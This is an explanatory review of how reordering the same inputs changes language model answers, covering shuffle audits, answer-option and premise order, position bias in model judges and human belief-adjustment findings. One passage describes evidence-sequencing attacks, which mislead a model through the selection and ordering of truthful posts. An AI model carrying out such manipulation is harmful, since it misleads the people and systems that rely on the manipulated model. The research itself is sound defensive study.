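# Order Effects and Evidence-Sequencing Attacks on Language Model Reasoning

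## What is an order effect, and when should order matter?

An order effect is a change in a language model's answer, or in the probability it states, caused only by rearranging the same inputs. People now give language models many kinds of material to weigh, such as search results, patient notes, and messages from colleagues. A search engine or other software often orders this material for reasons unrelated to the question, but the order can still affect the answer.

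Suppose a model must choose between two ways of running a software project. One note reads "The required system is Agile", another reads "The required system is Waterfall", and nothing in the notes favours either. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave pairs like this to Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, under neutral headings such as "Document A", and compared the probabilities of the two answer words in both orders. For 12 of 13 word pairs, the model leaned towards whichever note came first. Swapping the notes changed the odds of a given word by a factor of about 2.6, and rewording the sentence slightly in both notes raised that factor to nearly six.

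Order can also change the answer itself, which is a stronger effect than a lean. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) includes a question about a Freida Pinto film for which the same evidence in three orders produced three different answers, only one of them correct.

### Context, answers and beliefs

A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". Models also have knowledge from training stored in their weights, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls parametric memory. Shuffling the documents doesn't change the weights, so an order effect must come from how the model handles its context.

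The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given every token so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and Lusch, 2026) uses these conditional probabilities to trace a response back to parts of its prompt. The model's choice of token usually involves some chance, so running the same prompt twice can give two different answers. Careful studies therefore include a same-ordering control, which repeats runs on one fixed order to measure how often answers change without reordering.

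This procedure doesn't guarantee that two arrangements will produce the same result. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) explains that an exact statistical prediction from unordered observations doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed, whereas a transformer, the network design behind most language models, reads them as a sequence with positions.

Researchers use a model's "belief" to mean either of two things. One is an answer probability, the probability the model gives to a token such as "true" when it answers. The other is a stated probability, the number the model writes when asked how likely a claim is. Whether either should be called a belief is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, which were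 kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities were fairly good estimates of the hidden number, again mostly in capable models. So "belief", used here without implying inner experience, is a useful summary of how a strong model will respond but a less reliable one for a weak model.

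A model's final answer can also differ between evidence orders even when its probabilities barely do. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early evidence in medical cases and kept everything after a certain point the same. At that point, most of the models gave the candidate diagnoses nearly the same probabilities whichever order they had seen, yet 6.2 to 20.6% of the paired runs ended in different outcomes. Some of these differences are presumably due to chance, but a study that measures only probabilities could miss changes in the model's final recommendation.

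### The standard of comparison

We need a standard of good reasoning to judge whether an order effect is a mistake. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state using odds. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The change that a piece of evidence produces in the claim's log-odds is called its weight of evidence.

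Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) compute this weight in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* from the probabilities a model states before and after each new laboratory result. They express it in decibans (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

Suppose we start with a 50% belief that a burglar set off a warehouse alarm. A guard reports a forced door, which is four times as likely if a burglar set off the alarm as if something else did (+6 dB). The gate camera shows nobody, which is half as likely if it was a burglar (−3 dB).

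| Order of the evidence | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced door, then empty footage | 50% (0 dB) | 80% (+6 dB) | 67% (+3 dB) |
| Empty footage, then forced door | 50% (0 dB) | 33% (−3 dB) | 67% (+3 dB) |

The two orders produce different intermediate beliefs, as they should, and the same final belief. The table also shows why log-odds are a better measure than probability. The footage has a weight of −3 dB in both orders, but it lowers the probability by 13 points in one and 17 in the other, which could be mistaken for unequal treatment.

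Each item has the same weight in either position only if the two items are independent given whether the claim is true, and often they are not. If a newspaper merely copies the guard's report, whichever of the two comes second adds almost nothing. Their combined weight is the same in either order, because the probability of receiving both items does not depend on which one the reader opens first. Order should therefore not affect the final belief, but it can affect how much each item changes the reader's belief.

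Evidence is exchangeable when its order carries no information, so any arrangement should lead to the same belief. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) formally defines a sequence of observations as exchangeable if it has the same joint probability under every permutation. The standard example is flips of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden rule once (the coin's bias) and then generated every observation independently from it. Learning the rule therefore requires knowing only how many times each result occurred. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applies the same requirement to a model's predictions, which should not depend on the order of the observations in its prompt.

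Order should not matter in deduction either, because the same conclusions follow from a set of premises in any order. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, therefore treats reordering premises as a change of presentation only.

A good forecaster can still fail to meet this standard. Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to predict the results of biology experiments, then moved the same evidence to different positions in the prompt. The version with the best overall forecasting score also had the largest bias towards early evidence, at 1.01 dB. A shift of that size would move a belief from 50% to about 56%.

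### When order should change the answer

Much material is not exchangeable, and a model that ignored its order would be wrong. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests models on both exchangeable and non-exchangeable data. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials has no bearing on the current one. Models fine-tuned on such data gave almost the same predictions after a shuffle, as they should. In the other task, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous reply. Shuffling these trials produces a series of offers that the procedure could never have generated, and the fine-tuned models' predictions appropriately changed.

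Much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up the order of events with the order of the text. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) uses three reports about a storm, written 96, 48 and 12 hours before a reference time. In the first, the storm is a tropical depression. In the second, it has reached Category 2 and threatens a port. In the third, gale-force winds are more than 80% likely, and the port restricts ships. According to the paper, the restriction seems justified when the reports appear in forward order and premature when they appear in reverse. The sequence of events surely matters to that judgment. But each report gives its hour, so a careful reader could sort them, and their order on the page should then make no difference. Without the hours, the order on the page may be the only clue to the sequence of events.

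Order also matters when a later report corrects an earlier one. If a hospital reports twelve injured and an hour later corrects this to nine, the new figure should replace the old one, not be averaged with it. If neither report gives a time, a reader can reasonably guess that the one later in the text is newer. Similarly, a user who asks for French and then for English should get English, unless a standing rule outranks both requests.

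Researchers therefore have to screen their material before they shuffle it. Paruchuri and colleagues removed questions that refer to an image by its position, which were 52 of 70 items in one image benchmark and 5 of 200 in another. Researchers also need to check whether reordering the evidence moves the instructions. *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test that swapped an image with a block of text containing both a false description and the task instructions. Moving the image last cut the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 percentage points. When the instructions stayed at the front, the same move on the same examples raised that share by 9.5 points, so the direction of the original result depended on moving the instructions along with the description.

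Order also matters in hearsay, though less obviously. Suppose Ann reports an event 90% of the time when she has seen or heard of it, and 10% of the time when she has not. Ben never invents anything but passes on only half of what reaches him. If Ann is the eyewitness and Ben relays her account, a report is nine times as likely to get through if the event happened as if it didn't (45% against 5%). If Ben is the eyewitness and Ann relays, the ratio falls to five (50% against 10%), because Ann sometimes reports the event even when Ben has told her nothing. Swapping the witnesses would have no effect if each were as likely to miss an event as to invent one.

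People find it hard to judge when order should matter. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked lay participants what happens when two witnesses of unequal reliability swap places in a chain of testimony. The swap mattered by a Bayesian analysis, yet 49.18% said that order had no impact and only 24.59% picked the better order. So insensitivity to order can be an error too. Order matters here because who told whom is part of the evidence, but shuffling the sentences that describe the chain should still not affect the judgment.

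### Primacy, recency and the human findings

Primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, and recency is the extra influence of what comes last. Language models show both. Fitch's notes produced primacy. Li and colleagues found something closer to recency when they paired an image or a recording with a conflicting description and told the model to answer from the attachment. Putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

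The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from psychology, where they cover two different findings. Testing himself in the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that how well a person recalls an item depends on its place in the list. People tend to remember the first and last items best and the middle ones worst. A common explanation is that people rehearse the early items more and still have the last ones in short-term memory. A distracting task of 15 to 30 seconds can remove the last items' advantage.

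Order also affects persuasion. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave students a document for one side of a controversial issue and then one for the other side, and whichever they read first had more influence. In 1950 Cromwell reported that later arguments had more influence. Psychologists now accept that both effects occur. In Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, which one occurs depends partly on whether people judge after each item or only at the end.

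Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments on impressions of personality are the closest human parallel to shuffling documents. Asch read students a short list of someone's traits, and reversing the list changed the impression they formed. The two reversal experiments were small, with 58 and 99 participants according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic studies for AI systems. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested language models in a similar way with 200 pairs of job-style candidates and found no single pattern. When both candidates appeared in one prompt, ChatGPT preferred the one with the positive adjectives first, Gemini preferred each equally often and Claude refused to choose. When each candidate had a separate prompt, ChatGPT and Claude mostly gave equal ratings, but where the ratings differed, both models favoured the candidate with the negative adjectives first,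 the opposite of ChatGPT's preference in the joint prompt.

For both models and people, recalling an item is different from being influenced by it. Li and colleagues tested Idefics3 on a set of photographs, each shown with a text. When the text was unrelated to the image, the model answered correctly from the image 96.5% of the time whether the image came first or last, so position did not affect its ability to read the image. When the text contradicted the image, the model followed the image 66.9% of the time with the image first and 95.0% with it last. A test of whether a model can find a fact in a long document would not have detected this order effect.

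### Selection, wording and order

Someone who wants to mislead a model with accurate material can choose which items to show, how to word them and in what order to put them. Selection can mislead even an ideal reasoner, unless the reasoner suspects that someone has selected the evidence. In the warehouse case, a perfect Bayesian who doesn't see the camera footage and takes the remaining evidence at face value arrives at 80% instead of 67%. Reordering exchangeable evidence can mislead only a reader who already departs from the Bayesian standard. Wording falls between the two, since a heading such as "official guideline" may or may not carry real information about a source.

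Experiments that separate the three suggest that order often has the weaker effect, though not consistently. Fitch added labels and sentences that presented one note as an official guideline and the other as a fresh team update. In the condition with the cleanest comparison, this framing moved the answer about four times as much as position did. The position effect varied about fivefold with surface wording, so the fourfold ratio describes only one model and one template.

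*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared the effects of fact selection and fact order across 100 medical cases. Reranking the facts a model had gathered for itself raised its diagnostic score by 9.3 points, and replacing them with a set chosen in retrospect added another 26.7. Reversing the order of the retrospective set lowered the score by 26.0 points, almost as much as selection had raised it. However, the score appears to be an area under a curve that rewards reaching the diagnosis after fewer facts. If so, even a perfect reasoner would score higher with the most informative facts first, and these figures overstate how much of the order effect is error.

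An evidence-sequencing attack tries to mislead a model into accepting a conclusion, called the target claim, through the choice and order of inputs that are each true or harmless. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built such an attack from truthful social media posts and distinguished a post's influence on belief from the evidential support it gives. Evidential support is what the supplied evidence establishes, regardless of what the model believes after reading it. If a model sees both the forced door and the empty footage and states 90%, its answer is 23 points above the 67% that the evidence supports. If the attacker hides the footage and the model states 80%, the model has judged the evidence it saw correctly, but its answer is still 13 points higher than the full evidence supports.

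## How often does shuffling the same information change a model's answer?

In June 2026 Paruchuri and colleagues published Facet-Probe, an audit in which they gave 18 models the same questions with the material in six different orders. The average model changed its answer at least once on 35% of the questions, and the best model did so on 13.4%. Such figures depend on how many orders a researcher tries and how often the model changes its answer by chance.

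### How a shuffle test works

To test order effects, researchers choose which units of a prompt to shuffle, such as retrieved passages, answer options, images or the premises of a logic problem, and keep everything else in place. Four passages have 24 possible orders and six have 720, so researchers usually sample a few. Facet-Probe sampled six orders per question and used the same six for every model.

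The researcher then has to decide which answers count as the same. When answer options move, B in one order may have the same content as D in another, so each letter must be matched to its option before comparing. Short answers need to be standardized so that a difference in capitalization doesn't count as a change. Long answers are the hardest to compare because models rarely repeat their exact wording. In Facet-Probe's free-form tasks, the wording changed on 81 to 99% of items, so the team used another model to judge whether the six answers were equivalent. On 181 items with short known answers, the judge's rates of change were 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher than those from a direct check of whether the answer had switched between right and wrong. Some of that gap is legitimate, since the direct check misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

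An item counts as flipped if its answers are not all the same. With N items and K orders:

flip(i) = 1 if item i receives at least two different answers across the K orders, otherwise 0

flip rate = [flip(1) + flip(2) + … + flip(N)] / N

This measure shows whether an answer can change, which is what most users would want to know. It has an awkward property, though, which is that trying more orders can only raise it. Suppose a model gives one answer in 90% of the possible orders and another answer in the remaining 10%. The chance that K randomly drawn orders include both answers is

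1 − 0.9^K − 0.1^K

which is 18% for two orders, 27% for three, 47% for six and 72% for twelve. The model is equally unstable in all four cases. Flip rates from studies that tried different numbers of orders are therefore not directly comparable. If no item has more than two answers in play, the best model's 13.4% over six random orders would be only about 4.5 to 7% over two.

Some flips come from chance in the choice of tokens. Researchers can reduce this by setting the temperature, a parameter that controls how much chance enters that choice, to 0. The model should then always pick the most probable token, but commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. Researchers therefore calculate a flip rate for the same-ordering control too, and subtract it:

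excess due to order = flip rate over K orders − flip rate over K repeats of one order

The number of repeats has to match the number of orders, because chance flips accumulate across both. The result is an estimate for the whole set of items and doesn't identify which individual flips the order caused. It can be negative when chance variation is large.

Subtracting the answer changes that occur when the same order is repeated can greatly reduce the estimated effect of order. In one Facet-Probe test, Gemini-Flash 3 changed its answer on 21% of medical questions across six orders of the evidence, and on 15% across six repeats of a single order. The estimated effect of order is therefore 6 points, less than a third of the raw figure.

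### The Facet-Probe audit

All 18 models can read text and images. Six are commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other twelve have weights that anyone can download. The team tested them in May 2026 on 12 datasets of 70 to 200 items each, for more than 400,000 trials in all.

They shuffled five kinds of material, starting with the options of multiple-choice questions. For questions that require combining several facts, they shuffled short evidence passages and, in a separate test, whole documents of the kind a search system returns in ranked order. They also shuffled sets of images, many of them medical, and mixed sequences of text, tables and pictures from sources such as recipes and financial reports. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model's answer changed at least once across six orders.

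| Model | Answer options | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
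| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 40 | 41 | 28 | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43 | 46 | 25 | 19 | 51 | 37 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 40 | 42 | 19 | 26 | 61 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 29 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 60 | 39 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 59 | 39 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 44 | 46 | 19 | 33 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 46 | 47 | 23 | 33 | 53 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 45 | 50 | 28 | 23 | 65 | 42 |
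| MedGemma 4B | 57 | 58 | 34 | 19 | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67 | 57 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

No model gave the same answers in every order. Averaged across models, the share of items whose answers changed ranged from 24% for images to 50% for mixed material, although the mixed figure depends on which answers the judge model counted as equivalent. A model's consistency can vary with the kind of material. ChatGPT 5.5 has the lowest rate for answer options, at 9%, but changes its answer on 26% of items when ranked documents are reordered.

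The team ran the same-ordering control only on the two Gemini models, so every other rate in the table includes an unknown amount of random variation. These are the control results for two medical datasets at temperature 0:

| Material shuffled | Model | Six orders | Six repeats of one order | Excess due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Images | Gemini-Flash 3 | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
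| Evidence passages | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Evidence passages | Gemini-Flash 3 | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the order of the answer options accounted for about 51 to 75% of the Gemini models' flip rates. Chance accounted for a larger share at the higher temperatures common in everyday use, where the estimated excess over chance for answer options fell from about 5 points to about 2. Order still mattered at those temperatures. A separate estimate of how far accuracy swings between orders, with random variation removed, fell only from 17 to 14 points for Gemini-Flash 3. Chance seems to cause so many flips at high temperatures that the flip rate is a poor way to detect anything else.

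The team also ran a weaker check on all six commercial models. They asked each question three times in each order, took the majority answer, and recalculated the flip rates, which changed by at most 4 points. If chance had caused most of the flips, a majority vote should have removed many of them. So order probably matters for the Claude and ChatGPT models as well, but nobody has measured the size of the effect on them under the stricter control.

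More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. Part of this follows almost by definition, since a model that always gets the right answer cannot flip and one that guesses will flip constantly. The team also estimated capability from the same trials that produced the flip rates. Within the Qwen family, the mean flip rate fell from 62% for the smallest model to 31% for the largest, but the InternVL models hardly improved between 4 and 38 billion parameters.

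A model's stated confidence gives little indication that its answer could flip when the evidence is reordered. In a test on medical questions, seven models received the evidence in three pieces and stated their confidence after each. Their flip rates exceeded the doubt they expressed after the last piece by 8.8 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.1 points (ChatGPT 5.4-mini). This comparison is a little harsh because an item counts as flipped if the answer changes in any of the six orders, so a model that is rightly 90% confident in a single answer could still flip on more than 10% of items. That can hardly explain a gap of 62 points.

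When requests made the right software tool clear, shuffling the list of tool descriptions did not change either Gemini model's choice on any of 200 items. On a harder set of requests, the two models changed their choices on 52% and 55% of items. Changes to the prompt also helped the Gemini models on some text tasks, but not on visual ones.

Stronger models released since May 2026 may well change their answers less often, if consistency keeps improving with capability. No comparable audit of them seems to exist yet, and work from later in 2026 mostly covers smaller, older or more specialised systems.

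### The order of answer options

Order effects are easiest to study in multiple-choice questions, because the options are short and usually have no natural sequence. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, giving four orders for a four-option question. On 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On grade-school science questions, the rates were 6% and 30%. The models ran at temperature 0, but these figures include any random variation that remained.

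A model can flip often without favouring any particular slot. Hanna and Feng measured each model's accuracy with the right answer in each slot, then took the standard deviation of those accuracies. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU it was only 0.42 points, so the model did about equally well wherever the right answer was. Yet it flipped on 23% of the questions, presumably because the order helped it on some questions and hurt it on others, and these effects cancelled out. Asking Llama to reason before answering cut its standard deviation from 5.56 points to 0.81 but left its flip rate almost unchanged, at 53%.

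Comparing overall scores is a weak test because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases, then swapped the sentences in each pair. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 0.67 in both orders. That could mean that no answers changed, or that similar numbers changed in each direction. When the model had to predict which of two answers people would prefer, swapping the answers lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.51.

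Ignoring order can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tests decision models, which pick from a list of options instead of writing free text, on questions about social stereotypes. For one question, a model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". A researcher who tried only one order could have reported a prejudice about whichever group was listed first. Swapping the options changed Laya's answer on 22 to 33% of items, depending on the category of question.

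Some flips only show that the model is guessing. In *Maya a1* (2026), Laya's English version flipped on 19.7% of 605 English questions but on 36.4% of those in other languages, where it was close to guessing. Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce flips. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, turning off a nine-billion-parameter model's thinking step lowered its flip rate from 40–67% to 18–27%. However, the 32-token output limit may have cut the model's thinking short, which would make this an unfair test of reasoning.

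### Premise order in multi-step reasoning

Unlike answer options, which are alternatives, the premises of an argument work together. A reader may need one premise before another becomes useful, so an order can be inconvenient even though it doesn't change what the premises imply.

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard early experiment. Its problems consisted of facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The words were invented so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Every conclusion followed by the simplest kind of inference (if P then Q, P is true, therefore Q). The model had to write out a complete proof, and its answer was marked wrong if it made up a single fact or rule.

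The team generated 200 problems for each number of rules in the proof, from 4 to 12. Each problem came in five orders and with 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules mixed in, for 27,000 problems in total. They described each order by a number, τ, based on how many pairs of rules appear in the same order as in the proof. τ is 1 if all pairs do, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. At τ = 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are in proof order. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for problems with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones.

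| Model | Proof order (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reversed (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules appeared in the order of the proof. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved away from that order, but GPT-4-turbo did better with a full reversal than with a mild shuffle. One explanation is that a reversed list suits working backwards from the conclusion, which is also a valid way to find a proof.

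The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule wasn't usable yet, they sometimes invented the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of the problems when the rules were in proof order and in 30% when they were reversed.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models were overlooking rules in some part of the prompt. They gave PaLM 2-L problems with 12 relevant and 10 irrelevant rules and put the relevant ones together at the beginning, middle or end. When the relevant rules were in proof order, accuracy stayed between 35.0 and 36.5% wherever the block was. Reversing the rules within the block lowered it to 16 or 17%. In these short prompts, accuracy depended on the order of the relevant rules relative to each other.

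The same team tested models on 220 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They kept the final question in place and rearranged the other sentences by hand, with small edits for grammar. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, a rink has 75 cars: 12 red, two fewer green than red, three times as many blue as green, and the rest yellow. The correct number of yellow cars is 23. When the sentence "The rink also has yellow cars" came before the sentence about the blue cars, GPT-4-turbo left out the blue cars and answered 53.

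These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical rearrangement. To speed up the writing, the team had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and could use that order if it preserved the correct answer. Many of the errors also involved the sequence of events, which the rearranged text still conveyed but made harder to work out. In 45% of the cases where GPT-4-turbo solved the original and failed the rearranged version, it overlooked that something mentioned late in the text happened early in the story.

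The models from 2024 are obsolete, and newer ones solve problems of this kind far more reliably, but smaller open models still struggle in some languages. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) shuffled GSM8K problems in Hindi and Malayalam and found that accuracy fell by 2.8 to 33.1 points. Shuffling can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, so some of this loss may come from text that anyone would find harder to follow.

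In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good order makes problems easier, using mathematics problems ranging from grade-school questions to AIME, a demanding American competition. They chose problems that did not already present the facts in the order the published solution used them. GPT-4o listed the key facts in solution order, then rewrote each problem twice, once in that order and once in reverse. During the rewriting it saw only the problem and the list, to keep the solution from leaking into the new wording.

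Four models then attempted each version up to 15 times. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on problems in solution order, measured both by whether at least one attempt succeeded and by whether most did. The second measure matters more for everyday use, where people usually ask once. Reversing the facts mostly made the problems harder, but by less than solution order had made them easier, and in two settings the reversed version scored slightly higher than the original. This suggests the rewriting itself may have helped a little, perhaps by tidying the wording. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids this problem, and solution order still scored higher.

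DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, benefited less clearly. It was more likely to find the right answer at least once when the facts were in solution order, but the differences in its majority answers were marginal. The team also varied the limit on the length of its output and did not find that solution order helped more when the limit was tighter, as it might if a convenient order saved reasoning steps.

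Zhou and colleagues began with an experiment in Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows send execution left or right along a line of symbols. GPT-4o predicted the output best when the program ran from left to right, the order in which the model reads it. Accuracy dropped sharply when execution began at the right-hand end or crossed the line several times. This is weaker evidence that order matters, because a program that runs backwards is a different program, not a rearranged copy. The researchers suspect that models learn from human writing to work through facts in the order they appear.

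### Order bias in model judges

Developers now use language models to grade other models' work, often by showing the judge two answers and asking which is better. They can test whether order affects the judge's choice by running it just once more with the answers swapped. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, the result is called a flip.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured flip rates for 16 of them. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen between two chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in areas such as mathematics and coding where one answer is objectively better. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so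 the rates could differ with reasoning on.

They also measured position bias, which is how far the first-listed answer's share of wins departs from one half. Leaving ties aside, the link with the flip rate is simple. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, and s the share on which it picks the second-listed answer both times. Then

flip rate = f + s

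position bias = |f − s| / 2

A judge with no position bias can therefore still flip often, if its flips favor the first and second positions equally often. But the flip rate must be at least twice the position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias on MT-Bench, at 0.192, so it must have flipped on at least 38% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.002.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated runs. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it the best. Chance explains almost none of the flips in a judge this consistent, so high repeatability strengthens the case for an order effect. Studies of judges have used this kind of control for some time. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured "repetition stability" alongside consistency when the order was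 swapped.

The strength of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was near the middle of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, with a bias of 0.041. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on pairs of text summaries and recorded 908 cases in which its verdict depended on the order. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first summary both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 cases for the second summary and 38 for the first.

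Judges seem to flip most when the candidates are close in quality. In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) announced in April 2026, judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped in 45% of the decisive comparisons, and GPT-5.4 in 66%. A judge choosing at random would flip in 50%, so the median rate is roughly what indifference would produce, and it arguably does little harm if the versions are equally good. GPT-5.4's rate is harder to excuse, because flipping much more often than chance requires a systematic position bias.

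Flips do not necessarily lower a judge's measured accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when one of two answers is correct and the judge flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Swapping the answers leaves average accuracy on such pairs unchanged, so a score from one order can look good while hiding the flips.

The direction of the bias can also depend on how good the candidates are. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) had several models compare résumés. The models favoured the candidate listed first when all the candidates were strong, and those listed later when the candidates were weaker. When comparing three résumés at a time, they also tended to favour the middle one.

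## Does early or late evidence carry more weight?

Some language models give more weight to early evidence and others to late evidence, and the direction can depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Many of the shifts caused by reordering evidence change a model's confidence but not its answer, so the flip rate, which counts only changed answers, does not capture them.

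In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine learning research proposal with a version that contained a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed how long it reasoned and how much confidence it reported. This effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4. One possible explanation is that a model reasons longer when the original comes second, and that longer reasoning lowers its confidence.

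### The belief-adjustment model

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model of human judgment, a person starts from their current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it for each new item. The size of the adjustment depends on how much room the belief has left to move:

after a supporting item: new belief = belief + s × (1 − belief)

after a refuting item: new belief = belief − r × belief

Here s and r are the strengths of the items, between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, a supporting item moves belief halfway to certainty and a refuting item moves it halfway to zero.

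| Order of the evidence | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then refutation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Refutation, then support | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The later item has more influence in both orders, a pattern called recency. The cause is a contrast effect, which Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*: the larger the anchor, the more the same disconfirming item moves it. The disconfirming item has a weight of −4.8 decibans when it comes first and −7.0 decibans when it comes second, whereas a Bayesian would give it the same weight in both positions.

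In the model, the two final beliefs differ by s × r whatever the starting point, so recency should grow with the strength of the conflicting items. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern in people. Recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value, and it persisted after training. The model predicts no order effect when all the items point the same way, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied this prediction to auditors.

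Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, also found a recency effect, in a game with 723 participants. Two contestants each revealed one stick from the same set of five, one trying to persuade a judge that the average stick was longer than five inches and the other that it was shorter. Two sticks equally far from five inches should have cancelled out, but the participants gave more weight to the second.

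Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy when people see a short series of simple items and judge only at the end. The first item then becomes the anchor, and they make a single adjustment for everything after it. The model also predicts a pull towards primacy in long series, because people become less sensitive to each new item. But according to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, researchers have not fully worked out which features of an experiment cause primacy and which cause recency.

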